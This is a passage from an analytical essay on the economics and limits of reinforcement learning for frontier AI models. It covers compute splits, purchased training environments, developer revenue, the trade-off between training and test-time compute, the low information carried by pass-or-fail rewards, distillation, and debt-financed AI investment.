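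Even if a developer disclosed how it split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the split would depend on whether it counted chip-hours or operations. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because chips are less busy while the model generates attempts. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer who gives both stages the same number of chip-hours performs half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

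The results help explain why developers moved money into this stage. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training therefore produced 18 months of improvements. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic are similar. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining result.

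These comparisons show that post-training can raise scores substantially without a better base model. They don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since post-training usually includes imitation too, and Anthropic ran the evaluations with different settings. The scores also don't show whether the base models could have solved the same tasks with more attempts.

### Human text and purchased environments

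Pretraining that increases model size and text in equal proportion will soon need more text than people write. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the text has to grow by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2, every year, which is twentyfold in under four years. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

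Pretraining has kept improving despite the shortage of text. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Better algorithms and text selection can get more out of the same supply. But METR found no comparable acceleration in what the models can do, and researchers disagree about why.

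Reinforcement learning relieves the shortage of text because a model produces its own attempts. But it creates a shortage of tasks worth attempting and verifiers to score the attempts. Developers now buy both from other companies. A *training environment* consists of a task, the tools for doing it and a way to score the result. For example, an environment might simulate an online shop's customer database and give the agent the task of issuing a refund. A program then checks whether the right customer received the right amount.

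*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Demand for training environments is likely to last, because a model soon learns all it can from each one, as Xu and colleagues' model did with most of its mathematics problems.

The environments developers buy also depend on human knowledge, because someone has to choose the task, build the simulated workplace and define success. An agent can still find an unfamiliar solution, since the verifier checks the refund and not the steps that led to it. But most customers want agents that do existing jobs, so these environments will tend to reward competence at those jobs, and only a few will reward solutions that nobody has found yet.

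### Revenue and the race to stay ahead

Reinforcement learning works well on programming because code is easy to verify, and customers pay well for help with programming. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes explosive growth in demand for coding and agentic work. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had passed $65 billion by August.

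The developer with the best model can spend this revenue on more computing power. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, so a developer is less likely to be left with idle chips.

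Automating AI research could make a lead even more valuable. A developer whose models speed up its research should get better models sooner, and those may speed up research again. If AI doubles the leader's pace and raises a rival's by half, the leader does two years' work in a year while the rival does 18 months' work, so the gap widens by six months' work.

Large budgets may also help developers find better algorithms, because some algorithms save little compute in small runs but a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that could afford only small experiments might discard it.

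It is uncertain how much AI has already sped up AI research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the rate of OpenAI's progress on Epoch's capabilities index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did once, in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, reinforcement learning produced a large commercial gain, but the gain is little evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research. A developer may still invest on the chance that it will, because falling behind could be hard to reverse.

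### Paying once for training or every time for search

A developer can also improve answers by letting the model compute for longer on each one. Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how this trades off against training, using AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Playing strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the rate was the same on boards of different sizes.

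Jones suggests a simple explanation for why strength might grow this way. Each program acts as if it had a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the program that picks the better strategy wins. A program with twice as many strategies as its opponent has the best one two times out of three. This explanation fits the win rates in one game and doesn't require counting actual strategies.

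Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a program keep the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one substituted so easily for the other. The likely explanation is that a search at test time only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions the program may face.

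Whether to spend more on training or on test-time compute depends on how often the model will be used. Suppose training costs $10 million and each answer costs 15 cents. At Jones's exchange rate, spending $100 million on training would reduce the cost of an answer to about 1 cent, and the extra $90 million would pay for itself after roughly 640 million answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but someone who wants a single proof would do better to spend the money on test-time compute.

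Extra training compute seems to replace less test-time compute in reinforcement learning on language models than it does in Hex. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to get the improvement that 100 times more test-time compute gives. At that rate, 10 times more reinforcement learning compute gives the same improvement as only about 3 times more test-time compute, compared with 15 times more in Hex. The comparison is rough because Jones counted all of the training compute, while Ord counted only the last stage.

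Ord argues that developers could afford such increases at first because they started from a very low base, but that further increases will soon be impractical. For example, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning could grow about 27-fold before it cost as much as pretraining, but a 10,000-fold increase would cost 375 times as much as pretraining. Ord therefore expects most future gains from this kind of training to require longer reasoning, which customers pay for with every answer.

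Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast and that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning. Both points are reasonable. Falling prices make longer reasoning affordable sooner, although they don't change how much test-time compute is needed to substitute for a given amount of training compute at a given moment.

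### How little a single attempt teaches

Ord has a more basic explanation for the high cost of reinforcement learning, which is that a pass-or-fail result carries very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning the result provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when success and failure are equally likely, 0.08 bits at a 1% success rate and about 0.0015 bits at 0.01%. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that models of o1's generation produced more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on their longest problems, and so gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. In pretraining, a single token that the model had given a 25% chance provides two bits.

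The problem may get worse as developers train on longer tasks. Ord cites METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, was doubling every seven months. If attempts get longer at the same rate and each receives a single score, the information per token halves every seven months.

One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in human text only reflect which of several equally good words the writer chose, while the result of an attempt is direct evidence of whether the model can do the task. Low information per attempt also means that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute at every scale, but it doesn't by itself explain why returns would diminish faster than those of pretraining. That would require the information per unit of compute to keep falling during training, as it does if attempts get longer.

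The one-bit limit also applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website that AlphaGo's successors received hundreds of bits per game, because the network imitated the full set of move probabilities that its search produced. Partial credit and rewards for individual steps also provide more information, but only if someone can supply them reliably. A stronger base model also helps because it moves the success rate on hard problems closer to one half.

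A discovery may not need many bits. Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the hint needed to find it, and for some proofs a short hint is enough. Once a single attempt has found a proof, a mathematician can use it immediately. The one-bit limit matters mainly for a developer who wants to turn that lucky attempt into a reliable skill.

### Copying, efficiency and borrowed money

Distillation lets a rival acquire such a skill much more cheaply. If a developer's model needs 10,000 attempts to find a solution, a rival who obtains the written solution can train on it for about one ten-thousandth of the cost of generating the attempts. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the copied skill can be more than superficial, since their distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

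Cloutier and colleagues say that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They describe a widespread fear that such cheap models will destroy the leading developers' profit margins. These models' progress may come from their developers' own research and training as well as from distillation.

Copying could raise or lower spending. It makes each advance less profitable by shortening the time in which a developer can charge extra for it. But it also gives leaders a reason to keep spending, because a leader that stops advancing will soon have nothing to charge extra for. Distillation spreads strategies that another model or person has already found, so an industry that only distilled would run out of new ones to copy.

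Greater efficiency could also reduce spending, but so far it hasn't. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the performance level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Customers have responded by using far more AI.

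In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The two leading developers' computing power has grown faster than that because their share of the world total has increased, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and theirs grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

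After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Progress would continue with a slower build-out, since even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

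Much of the money is now borrowed. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*). It estimates these companies' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion when leases, purchase commitments and guarantees are also counted, according to EconoTimes.

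If lenders became more cautious, developers might put off the largest pretraining runs before they cut spending on reinforcement learning. OpenAI improved its products a lot during 18 months on one base model. But if the coverage theorems hold in practice, a long period without better base models would make the hardest problems increasingly expensive to solve.

### Whether discovery needs the largest systems

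Several of the discoveries described earlier were cheap. Ataraxos became the best Stratego player in the world at a cost of a few thousand dollars. TTT-Discover improved the bound on Erdős's problem for about $500, and Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000 in computation.

Except for Ataraxos, though, these figures leave out the cost of building the language model. TTT-Discover began with an open model that OpenAI had already paid to train, and the October results came from one of the most capable models. A mathematician with $500 can benefit from a large investment without repeating it, much as a rival can through distillation.

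The final training of leading models also takes less computing than many people assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. They include models that were the most capable available at the time. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. McCandlish's figure covers single training runs and excludes the experiments that made them efficient, which may use much of Anthropic's computing.

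So a developer doesn't seem to need the largest training run to make discoveries, but it may need a model with very broad knowledge. A small model might never have combined the two fields behind the unit distance proof. The Stratego program didn't need that breadth, because it learned entirely from the game's rules and a fast simulator.

Developers also earn most of their revenue from programming and other work that people already know how to do, and they mostly choose training environments to improve at that work rather than to make discoveries. The unit distance proof was largely a by-product of building a general-purpose system. More spending may well produce more such by-products, but forecasts of revenue or average success rates can't be used to estimate how many.
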